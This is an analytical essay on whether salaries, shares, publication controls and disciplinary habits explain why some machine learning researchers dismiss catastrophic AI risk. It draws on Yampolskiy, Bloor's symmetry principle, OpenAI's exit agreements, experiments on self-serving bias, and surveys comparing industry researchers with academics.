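# Do career, commercial and disciplinary incentives explain why machine learning researchers dismiss AI risk?

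## What the incentive explanation claims

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most current artificial intelligence (AI) uses it. Some researchers, inside and outside the field, argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or a disaster of similar scale (the "catastrophic-risk claim"). Other machine learning researchers think the claim is false or less pressing than other problems, and some would prefer that nobody raised it.

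Both camps include capable people who can read the same papers, so the source of their disagreement may lie outside the evidence. One proposal is that researchers dismiss AI risk because they benefit from doing so, since their salaries, grants, publications and field's reputation all depend on AI development going ahead. This is an incentive explanation, which traces a belief or statement to what the person gains by holding or making it. Critics apply the same explanation to safety researchers, whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI, since worry about AI risk also brings in jobs and grants.

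### The charge in full

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, made the accusation at length in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which catalogues people's reasons for not worrying about AI risk. Most of his explanations for skepticism concern knowledge. Some skeptics have no training in the subject, some are experts in a different part of AI, and some have not read the literature or have met only its weaker arguments. His last category, "With Conflict of Interest and Bias", concerns motive.

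There he argues that a person whose career, funding, prestige and stock options depend on "unobstructed development of AI" will find it very hard to accept that the product may be unsafe and may need regulation or outside review. He quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that a man will struggle to understand something if "his salary depends upon his not understanding it". In his view, such people also have reason to fear that a first concession could bring extra safety costs and slower progress, then a moratorium like the one on human cloning, or a ban. He compares the industry with tobacco companies, whose representatives told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies, which rejected the link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better".

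The oil comparison and the Sinclair quotation describe different failings. An oil executive who denies a risk he knows is real is lying, while Sinclair's man sincerely fails to understand. If AI researchers are like the executive, many of them privately think the risk is real, and an anonymous questionnaire should reveal that. If they are like Sinclair's man, the questionnaire will reveal no hidden concern, because they believe what they say in public. Yampolskiy does not choose between the two or offer data on researchers that would help a reader choose. He calls the conflict of interest "unquestionable" and says that any ethics panel would flag it. He is probably right, but a panel can flag a conflict of interest without knowing whether it has affected anyone's judgement.

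People have attributed disbelief about machines to motive for about as long as the field has existed. In the paper in which he proposed the imitation game as a test of machine thinking, Alan Turing (1950) answered an objection he named "Heads in the Sand". People who raise it find the prospect of thinking machines dreadful and conclude, "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly but that most who think about the question, apparently including himself, feel this way to some degree. He traced the feeling to the wish that humans should be superior to the rest of creation, and he expected it to be strong in intellectuals because they value the power of thought more than other people do. He thought the argument was not substantial enough to need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

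Turing was writing about people who deny that machines can think, not people who deny that they are dangerous, and his account doesn't involve money. Yampolskiy still lists the objection, and he quotes a similar modern one from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans, could threaten people's sense of self-worth enough that some would reject true information about it. Pride in human intellect gives someone who builds AI a reason to doubt that machines will match it, while owning shares in an AI company gives the same person a reason to believe that they will and that they will be safe. Since "incentives" in general could explain either opinion, the explanation is informative only when it names a particular incentive and the people subject to it.

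### Denial, low priority and silence

Many machine learning researchers do not dismiss the risk. Yampolskiy himself points to open letters on AI that thousands of practitioners signed. The incentive explanation therefore has to account for why some researchers dismiss the risk when colleagues in similar jobs do not, which is a narrower question than the charge suggests. "Dismiss" also covers three things, and an incentive may affect each separately.

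One is denial. In 2009 a presidential panel of the AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, reviewed concerns about humans losing control of intelligent machines. In a report that Yampolskiy quotes, the panel was skeptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. It also suggested telling people how unlikely it thought these radical outcomes were.

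A researcher may instead give the risk low priority. Yampolskiy describes the common argument that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the opacity of present systems should come before dangers from machines that do not yet exist. Someone who argues this way may think catastrophe just as likely as a worried colleague does, and disagree only about where additional time and money should go.

The incentive explanation also covers silence about risk. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted its authors, worried that such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. He gives no names or numbers, so this is an anecdote, but here the researchers themselves brought up the incentive, whereas in the other two cases a critic has to infer it. They could have wanted to protect research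 funding whether or not they thought the danger was real.

A company rule against unapproved interviews would silence researchers without changing their beliefs. Generous funding for research on algorithmic bias would give its recipients a reason to rank bias above extinction, which they could do without denying the risk of extinction. Share options might better explain denial, but only among people who hold them, and many university researchers do not.

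### Four routes from incentive to outcome

Incentives could produce dismissal of AI risk through selection, self-censorship, the choice of what to study, or motivated reasoning. These mechanisms leave different evidence, and showing that researchers gain from dismissing the risk does not establish which of them are at work.

Selection affects who works at companies that build advanced AI. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely may turn down jobs there or resign. The remaining staff would then be less worried than average, even though nobody changed their mind for money. If so, new recruits should already be less worried than their peers when they start, opinions should not shift the longer people stay, and worried employees should leave at a higher rate. Selection can also have the opposite effect, since someone alarmed about AI may join a company to make its systems safer.

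People self-censor when they keep quiet about a belief because stating it could harm them. This changes what they say but not what they believe. If researchers self-censor, their anonymous answers should differ from their public ones, and they should become more outspoken once they no longer need an employer's goodwill. A forum post, *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* (existential risks from AI with general, human-level ability), illustrates the idea with invented characters. Alan, a manager at a technology company, believes that AI will make him rich. When a journalist asks him about existential risk, he talks about his firm's security team and its testing, because anything else would get him into trouble with the public relations department. Ada, a young researcher, speaks after two confident senior speakers and drops the slides on existential risk from her talk because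 she is afraid of looking foolish. Afterwards she tells herself that they know the field better and that her fears are probably mistaken.

Ada is fictional, so her case cannot show how common this is, but it does show a problem with the test. Her silence began as caution and became something close to belief. If she had answered an anonymous questionnaire a year later, it might have shown no gap.

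Incentives may also affect which questions researchers consider. A doctoral student picks problems that a supervisor can fund and a conference will accept, and so may never consider the arguments for catastrophe. Researchers who dismiss the risk by default in this way would know little about the arguments, hold their opinions weakly, and be ready to change them after some reading.

David Krueger, who had spent ten years in the field, describes a similar pattern in *Facing AI extinction* (2023). He once assumed that other researchers had good reasons for their lack of concern, but came to think the main reasons were "cultural and historical". By 2012, he wrote, several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the old worry again, researchers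 were too quick to dismiss it as ignorance and science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. This account does not involve pay, and a field can neglect a question out of habit, so it is as much a rival to the incentive explanation as an instance of it. Separating habit from incentive would require checking whether attention follows rewards, for example whether researchers take up the question when grants for it appear.

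Yampolskiy's remedy fits Krueger's diagnosis better than Sinclair's. He writes that education seems to be the only way to reduce denial among AI researchers, and that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Education would work on people who have not read that literature, but it should do little for people whose salaries give them a reason not to understand it.

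Finally, motivated reasoning is judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. It changes what researchers sincerely believe, so their public and anonymous answers should agree. Their opinions should shift when their stake changes, even without new evidence. The most specific sign would be researchers demanding more of an argument for danger than of an equally good argument for safety. That is hard to show outside a laboratory, because someone first has to establish that the two arguments are equally good.

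Some of the predictions overlap. If company researchers rate the risk lower than university researchers do, even anonymously, then selection, motivated reasoning, or a difference in what people learn about AI in the two settings could each explain it. Following the same people as they change jobs would distinguish these explanations better than any single survey.

### The symmetry principle

Worry about AI risk has causes, just as dismissal does, and the sociology of knowledge has a well-known rule for explaining such opposing beliefs, called the symmetry principle. David Bloor, at the University of Edinburgh, stated it in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) as part of his Strong Programme for explaining scientific belief. Sociologists who follow the programme look for the causes of all beliefs, true or false, including their own. As Jeff Kochan summarises it in *Finitude, Humility, and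 the Bloor-Latour Debate*, the principle is that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs, or rational and irrational ones.

Bloor was opposing a division of labour that the philosopher Larry Laudan stated as a rule. Laudan's rule, quoted in Karyn Freedman's *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* (2005), is that the sociology of knowledge may explain a belief only if the belief's rational merits cannot. Yampolskiy roughly follows this rule. He defines AI risk denial as doubt that is unwarranted and contradicts a scientific consensus, though he allows that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about future systems, where the evidence is weaker. He explains denial by ignorance, biases and financial interests such as stock options, while treating concern about AI risk as a response to evidence. Yet safety researchers, including Yampolskiy,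 also have careers and reputations and need funding.

Bloor's case against this procedure rests on an example from physics, which Kochan recounts. Robert Millikan took his experimental data to confirm that electrons exist, while his contemporary Felix Ehrenhaft took his own data to refute it. If Millikan was right, electrons were acting on both men's apparatus and helped to cause Ehrenhaft's disbelief as well as Millikan's belief. A factor common to both cannot explain why they differed. Suppose that two machine learning researchers read the same results about the same system, and only one comes away alarmed. Anyone who says that the results persuaded one and money influenced the other is explaining half of the difference by something both researchers had. An explanation that counts the unworried researcher's shares as relevant must also count the worried researcher's grants. The argument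 applies only when the researchers share the same evidence. If one has read the case for catastrophe and the other has not, as Krueger says often happens, that difference in evidence can explain their difference in opinion.

The standard objection to symmetry is that it gives evidence no role in explaining what scientists believe. The sociologist Bruno Latour asked how an object could have any part in the story "if it makes no difference". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Laudan and several other philosophers hold that scientists are persuaded by what they regard as the best evidence or argument, and that bad science results when other considerations prevail. Bloor replied that critics had misread him. In François Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), he said that the principle calls for "equal curiosity"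 about true and false beliefs but does not make them equally valid, and that it presupposes some are true and others false. He called it "completely indefensible" to read the Strong Programme as saying that evidence does not influence scientists. The electron affects both physicists, but it cannot explain why their beliefs differ.

This answers Latour, but Freedman's objection is harder to meet. She accepts most of Bloor's picture, including the idea that standards of rationality come from social life, but still rejects symmetry. She argues that a person who tests a belief against accepted standards of evidence has arrived at it by a different process from a person who holds it because of a grudge or a drug. If both count as the "same type" of cause, the phrase has lost its meaning. She seems to be right, and this limits what symmetry can require here. Careful reasoning may well explain one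 researcher's opinion and share options another's, but anyone explaining those opinions has to apply the same tests to both, and can't assign the causes according to the conclusion each researcher reached. This rule is milder than Bloor's original one, though he may have moved towards it himself. A critic argues in *The social construction of social constructionism* that the theses Bloor defended in the second edition of his book are substantially weaker than the original ones.

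Incentives also don't always lead researchers away from the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Kitcher used models to try to show that a community of scientists who care more about credit than truth can still make progress if it distributes credit in the right way. A machine learning researcher who wants fame could earn it by demonstrating a danger or by refuting a bad argument for one. Which of these is better rewarded depends on who provides the reward, and a company with a product to sell has different reasons to reward research than a university or a grant committee does.

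## Company employment: pay, shares and permission to speak

Yampolskiy's charge fits company employees better than anyone else in the field, because a company that sells AI controls their salaries, their shares, the computers they need for experiments and their permission to publish.

### Who applies and who leaves

The best-known departures were from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AI with general, human-level ability, and only about 16 were left. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, rather than an organised walkout. Jan Leike, who helped lead a team working on how to control AI more capable than humans, had complained on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles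 Brundage, the head of the AGI Readiness team, left in October, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up the team and moving its staff elsewhere.

Selection predicts this, but the count is one former employee's estimate, and he had left in protest. It also lacks a comparison with turnover in the rest of the company. Rival companies were recruiting all kinds of OpenAI staff, so losing half a team in a year may not have been unusual.

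Not everyone who left OpenAI left the industry. Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI employees had founded with more emphasis on safety. His move made OpenAI's staff slightly less worried on average and Anthropic's slightly more so, but a survey that pooled the two would not have detected the change. It is even harder to observe who selects themselves out before being hired, because a student who never applies to an AI company out of fear of its product leaves no record.

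### Pay and shares

AI companies pay partly in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them in instalments over several years and lose the rest if they leave early. An employee may therefore have most of their current and expected wealth in one company.

Pay influences where researchers work. In January 2026 several prominent staff left Thinking Machines, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and some returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages". Fortune suggested access to computing power as another reason, since new laboratories lack the huge chip clusters that established ones own.

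Nothing in that episode suggests that anyone's opinion of AI risk changed along with their employer, but it does suggest looking for dependence on the industry as a whole rather than on a single company. A researcher whom several companies want can think one of them reckless with little risk to their career. Concluding that nobody should be doing this work is a much greater risk, because all of those companies are building advanced AI and few employers outside the industry can match their pay or their computers.

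Shares could distort judgement about extinction even though shareholders would die along with everyone else, and so have reason to want an accurate answer. One engineer's opinion has almost no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, but it has a large effect on whether that engineer can enjoy the job and stay until the shares vest. An accurate belief could therefore leave the engineer worse off and give them almost no protection. This makes motivated reasoning possible but doesn't show that it occurs. Shares give an ordinary employee little reason to lie, however, because one person's public remarks seldom change what a company is worth, so an employee who keeps quiet is more likely to be thinking of a manager than of the share price.

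### Permission to publish

Employees usually need approval before they publish research or speak for the company, and some at OpenAI came to resent how it used this power. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarised a late 2025 WIRED investigation, which reported that the company had become "more guarded" about releasing its economic research team's negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace. At least two people had reportedly quit over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a farewell message reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote that the team was torn between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

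The evidence is one message and some unnamed sources, and the suppressed subject was unemployment rather than extinction. A company that is nervous about job losses could be less nervous about human extinction. A finding that a product will put accountants out of work can upset customers and legislators this year. Extinction is a more remote subject, and OpenAI's chief executive had talked about it himself. Cunningham's team may therefore be under more pressure than colleagues who study catastrophe.

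Approval rules can still affect beliefs, including those of people who work elsewhere. If companies publish their reassuring results and withhold their worrying ones, even a careful, honest university researcher with no stake in the answer will underestimate the risk, because the published literature is a biased sample.

Brundage described these pressures in an essay on his departure from OpenAI. He wrote that the company reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important, though he considered some restrictions reasonable in a company. He also wanted to be less biased, saying it was difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day. His testimony carries some weight because he left on good terms and was describing his own judgement rather than an opponent's. But the bias he described concerned OpenAI,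 and he did not say that working there had made him doubt the dangers of AI, which he had studied during his time there.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can restrict what people say even after they leave a company. In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), a report for the news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which Piper thought were likely to be worth millions of dollars. Some employees had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

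Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. His statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said that it should never have been there and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained documents that contained such provisions and that Altman had reportedly signed. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It told them that it would not cancel vested shares whether or not they had signed.

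Altman's point that OpenAI never used the provision is relevant to how the company treated people, but much less to whether they kept quiet. Someone with a week to decide whether to sign or risk losing most of their savings could not have known that the company would not carry out the threat.

The agreements are the clearest evidence that a leading AI company paid for silence, though the silence was about OpenAI rather than AI risk. A former employee who had signed could still write that advanced AI might kill everyone, but not that OpenAI was making this more likely by skipping tests. The terms therefore left former employees mostly free to give general warnings, but did a lot to stop the specific testimony that would help outsiders judge whether those warnings were justified.

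Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He expected to lose his shares, which he later told the New York Times were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later changed its policy, so he could keep them, but he did not know that when he refused. Since he expected to lose so much, it is hard to doubt that his concern was sincere. It is impossible to say how many colleagues agreed with him but signed anyway, because the agreement would have stopped them from saying so.

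The following month Kokotajlo helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories listed dangers up to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and argued that companies had financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names,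 while a current Google DeepMind employee signed under his own name.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. In the newspaper article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. Platformer suggested that agreements the signatories had signed might have prevented them from saying more. That is plausible, but people with little to report would also have written a vague letter. The four anonymous signatures are firmer evidence of self-censorship, because they came from people who held a view about AI risk but would not put their names to it while OpenAI employed them.

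### From interest to sincere belief

An agreement can stop people from talking, but Sinclair was describing a man whose salary gives him a reason not to understand. To show that a stake changes what people sincerely believe, researchers need to assign it to people who did not choose it. Two groups of experiments have done this, though neither involved AI.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment based on a lawsuit over a road accident in Texas. The experimenters assign one participant to play a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and another to play the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and know that the other has read them too. They have 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and they lose money in legal fees for every five minutes that pass without a deal. If they never agree, a judge's decision determines the payment.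 Before they bargain, each privately guesses what the judge awarded and earns a reward for guessing accurately, so wishful thinking makes them less likely to earn it.

Participants' guesses still favored their own side. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that in the 1993 version, which had 160 students, those playing the motorcyclist guessed $14,527 higher on average than those playing the driver. Their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Both gaps are large compared with the award, which was $30,560.

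A 1995 version of the experiment, described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), tested when the bias arises. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file. Others read it and made their guesses first, and learned their side only just before negotiating. The experimenters expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they had already made. Pairs who knew their roles from the start did fail to settle more often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), which reviews this work, concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

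That effect is probably real, but the original estimate of its size is unreliable. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found that early knowledge of the roles again made settlement less likely, but by much less than in the original. A statistical comparison of the original result with no effect mostly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless called the replication a success. The effect was in the same direction, and the way participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the drop in settlements.

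If the finding carries over to AI, it matters when a researcher first encounters the case for catastrophe. A researcher who studied it before joining a company already has an estimate and should be fairly resistant to bias, while one who first hears it after several years there, with shares still to vest, would read it as the motorcyclist reads the driver's testimony. If Krueger is right that most AI researchers had never looked into the arguments, many of them would be in the second position.

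Babcock and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the bias. They had 98 business students play the same case, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own side before guessing. The two sides' guesses differed by about $21,800 on average without the list and $4,700 with it, and 35% of pairs failed to settle without it, against 4% with it. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not reduced it. Participants who were told about it expected their opponents to be biased and thought themselves immune. AI researchers would probably react in much the same way to having their conflicts of interest pointed out.

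Stark and Milyavsky tried the list on 468 law students and found that it reduced bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what was fair. They also cite a study in which a similar exercise did not help practising lawyers working on real cases. Deciding how much risk a company may fairly impose on the public is more like the judgements of fairness, where the bias persisted.

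These participants were mostly students considering an unfamiliar lawsuit, and practised arguers might be harder to sway. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) therefore surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. They asked about 19 motions and paid prizes for accurate answers. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, for example, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, the passport-free travel zone.

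Before they knew their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on the proposing side rated facts that favoured the motion about 7 percentage points more probable than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the proposing side would win most of the parallel debates. The question excluded the debater's own debate, so the difference was not just confidence in their own skill. The assigned side had no clear effect on how debaters divided money between charities, which was the study's measure of attitudes.

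Listening to the other side for an hour did little to change this. The gap in factual beliefs shrank to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence grew to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 euros to 50 made no statistically significant difference. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but no less biased about which side had the better case. Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies.

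A shift of 7 points will not turn someone who thinks extinction likely into someone who thinks it absurd. But the debaters had spent only 15 minutes on a side they would abandon later that day, while an employee may represent a company for a decade. Nobody knows whether the effect would accumulate over that time or stop growing after the first week. The experiments also studied people whose task was to persuade someone else. Executives, lobbyists and public speakers have that task, but an engineer who spends the day making a model run faster mostly does not, so the results give less reason to expect engineers to persuade themselves. However, Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters prepared more arguments for their own side than for the other, which contributed to the bias. An engineer who has only had to justify the job to friends and relatives may have done something similar on a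 smaller scale.

### Two researchers who changed jobs

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and LeCun each spent about a decade at a large technology company and then left.

Hinton joined Google in 2013. Two years later, while still working there, he put himself in "the camp that is hopeless" about the effects of advanced AI in a New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian, because he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. He did not expect such AI for decades. Asked why he continued his research, he said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

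When Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He changed his mind while Google was still paying him, and in the direction that a Google salary should have discouraged. He attributed the change to the surprising ability of recent language models, and did not say that he had secretly held the new view for years.

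In March 2023, while still at Google, he told the American network CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and added that this was all he would say. He said much more after resigning. He explained on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly. So he had been holding back, apparently out of consideration for his employer rather than fear of it. He was also 75 and thinking of retirement, which gave him weaker reasons to hold back than an employee with a mortgage and three more years until their shares vest.

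LeCun's case is harder to fit to the incentive explanation. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 while remaining a professor at New York University. Few people were asking machine learning researchers about extinction then, so there is no good record of his earlier views to compare with what he said later. He was already impatient with grand claims for AI, though, and that October he had complained online that hype had killed the field four times in five decades. In 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". That view suited Meta, which was releasing its models for anyone to download and would have suffered under strict regulation.

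He also argued publicly for years that large language models, on which Meta was spending enormous sums, would never lead to human-level intelligence. At the end of 2025 he left to found a company that would pursue a different approach. He later told the Financial Times that some people at Meta would have preferred him not to call language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. Since he criticized them anyway, it is not obvious that he let Meta decide what he said about risk. His view of language models also supports his view of risk, because a person who thinks present methods cannot produce human-level AI has less reason to fear them.

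LeCun's departure does not allow a clean before-and-after comparison either. He said he left over a disagreement about research, and as the founder of an AI company he still has a large financial interest in the technology. Hinton changed his mind while employed and spoke more candidly after he left, whereas there is no sign that employment changed LeCun's opinion in either direction. Both men could have found another position within days, so we can't infer much from their cases about people who could not.

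### When the employer is worried too

Several AI companies have said publicly that the risk is real, whereas the incentive explanation depends on them wanting their employees to dismiss it. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Thai PBS World listed the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic among the statement's more than 350 signatories, along with executives from Microsoft and Google. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that many of the others were academics and businesspeople, some of them staff of companies such as Google and Microsoft. An employee of one of these companies who warned of extinction was agreeing with management. If critics are right that companies can profit from alarm, a salary would push employees towards warning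 of extinction.

Few of Meta's staff signed the statement, although the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said it had asked many of them to. This is what we would expect if employment shapes belief, since Meta's chief AI scientist ridiculed the idea of extinction from AI and its staff had an incentive to agree with him. But the pattern could also result from selection. In 2023 a machine learning researcher with a good CV could choose between employers, and one who feared extinction would have been unlikely to choose Meta. Self-censorship would also explain the missing names, as would a sincere belief that the statement was wrong.

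One way to test whether jobs shape employees' beliefs or companies select people who already hold them would be to survey staff anonymously before and after a company changes its public position. If most of the staff stayed and their answers followed the new position within a year or so, selection could not explain the change. No AI company has published such survey results.

Even a company that takes extinction seriously has an interest in what its staff believe. It can employ people who think that AI is very dangerous and that their own company will handle it better than its competitors would, but it cannot easily employ people who think that building advanced AI is unforgivable. Altman signed the statement in the same month that he suggested OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then being prepared, a remark he soon withdrew. Agreeing that the danger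 exists committed him to very little, whereas the law could have cost his company money. It would be more revealing to ask employees at such companies whether their employer is being careful enough, and whether it should stop if it is not. On these questions, salary and shares give a worried employee the same incentive to side with the company as a researcher at Meta has, and OpenAI's exit agreements restricted this kind of criticism.

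## Do company researchers rate the risk lower than academics do?

Where surveys allow the comparison, company researchers and academics give almost the same estimates of the risk of extinction. If working for an AI company leads people to dismiss the risk, company researchers should give lower estimates than academics do, even when they answer anonymously.

### Extinction estimates in the AI Impacts survey

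The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 it emailed about 20,000 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses. Respondents answered one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5% among company researchers and 5% among academics.

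AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answers were:

| Effect on humanity | Company researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
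| Extremely bad (such as extinction) | 5% | 5% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Company researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics, but gave the bad outcomes as much weight. Their salaries or shares might explain the extra hope, as might daily contact with products that work.

Estimates varied more with other characteristics than with employer. The median estimate of extinction risk was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it, although some of the first group may have thought about it because they were already worried. The survey could therefore detect differences between groups of researchers.

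### Important, but not more urgent

Respondents' views on what the field should work on show more sign of dismissal. AI Impacts showed some of them a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will carry out a request to the letter, even if the result is not what people wanted. This is a version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. Of those shown it, 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

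Respondents who answer this way give the problem low priority but don't deny it, and an incentive could explain why. A researcher whose grants and publications concern something else has a reason to conclude that alignment can wait. There are also respectable arguments for waiting, for example that nobody can do useful work on a system before knowing how it will be built. Grace and colleagues report these answers for all respondents together, so the results don't show whether company staff are more willing to put the problem off.

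About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The definition they saw covered long-term existential risks, but also making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, so a person could agree without fearing extinction. 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many of them evidently also thought the risk was substantial, since at least 41% of the people who saw each of the three extinction questions gave an answer of 10% or more.

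### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

A team at University College London (UCL) argued that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as forecasters with special access to the future, and leaves little room for other concerns or for uncertainty. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take its own survey, and it analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and respondents answered in their own words.

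The team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. The most common were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Karanam, a member of the team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was similar in universities and in industry.

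About 125 respondents named existential risk, and if they were spread like the rest of the sample, only about 30 of them worked outside universities. With so few people, that comparison would not reliably detect a difference even if the worry were a third less common among company researchers.

Company researchers did differ from academics on some other questions. For example, more of them agreed that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Of the results in the UCL survey, this one best fits the incentive explanation, since public worry leads to regulation and companies would bear the cost. But a company researcher may think the public worries too much and still rate the risk the same as an academic does.

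Company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their main worry, by 7% to 4%, but it is hard to tell which incentive this would reflect. Some may have meant exaggerated claims about products, which benefit a company that is raising money, so they may have been speaking against their employer's interest. Others may have meant exaggerated fear. One answer that the team classed as hype objected to people who "overhype it or else see it as an evil in and of itself".

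In the survey, public and commercial interests conflicted most clearly over training data. Companies save a lot of money and effort if they can train models on any text or image they find online. Yet 43% of industry researchers said companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics. O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors on this question. Many of the industry researchers probably worked for firms that don't train large models. But if salaries had a strong effect on opinions, the gap should have been wider here than on almost any other question.

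Respondents' worries were more closely related to what they expected of the technology. Half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. About 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. LeCun's position fits this pattern. Employment might influence expectations about AGI too, but a company that tells investors it is building AGI would want its staff to believe that AGI is coming, and in this survey people who believed it were more worried about catastrophe.

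### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

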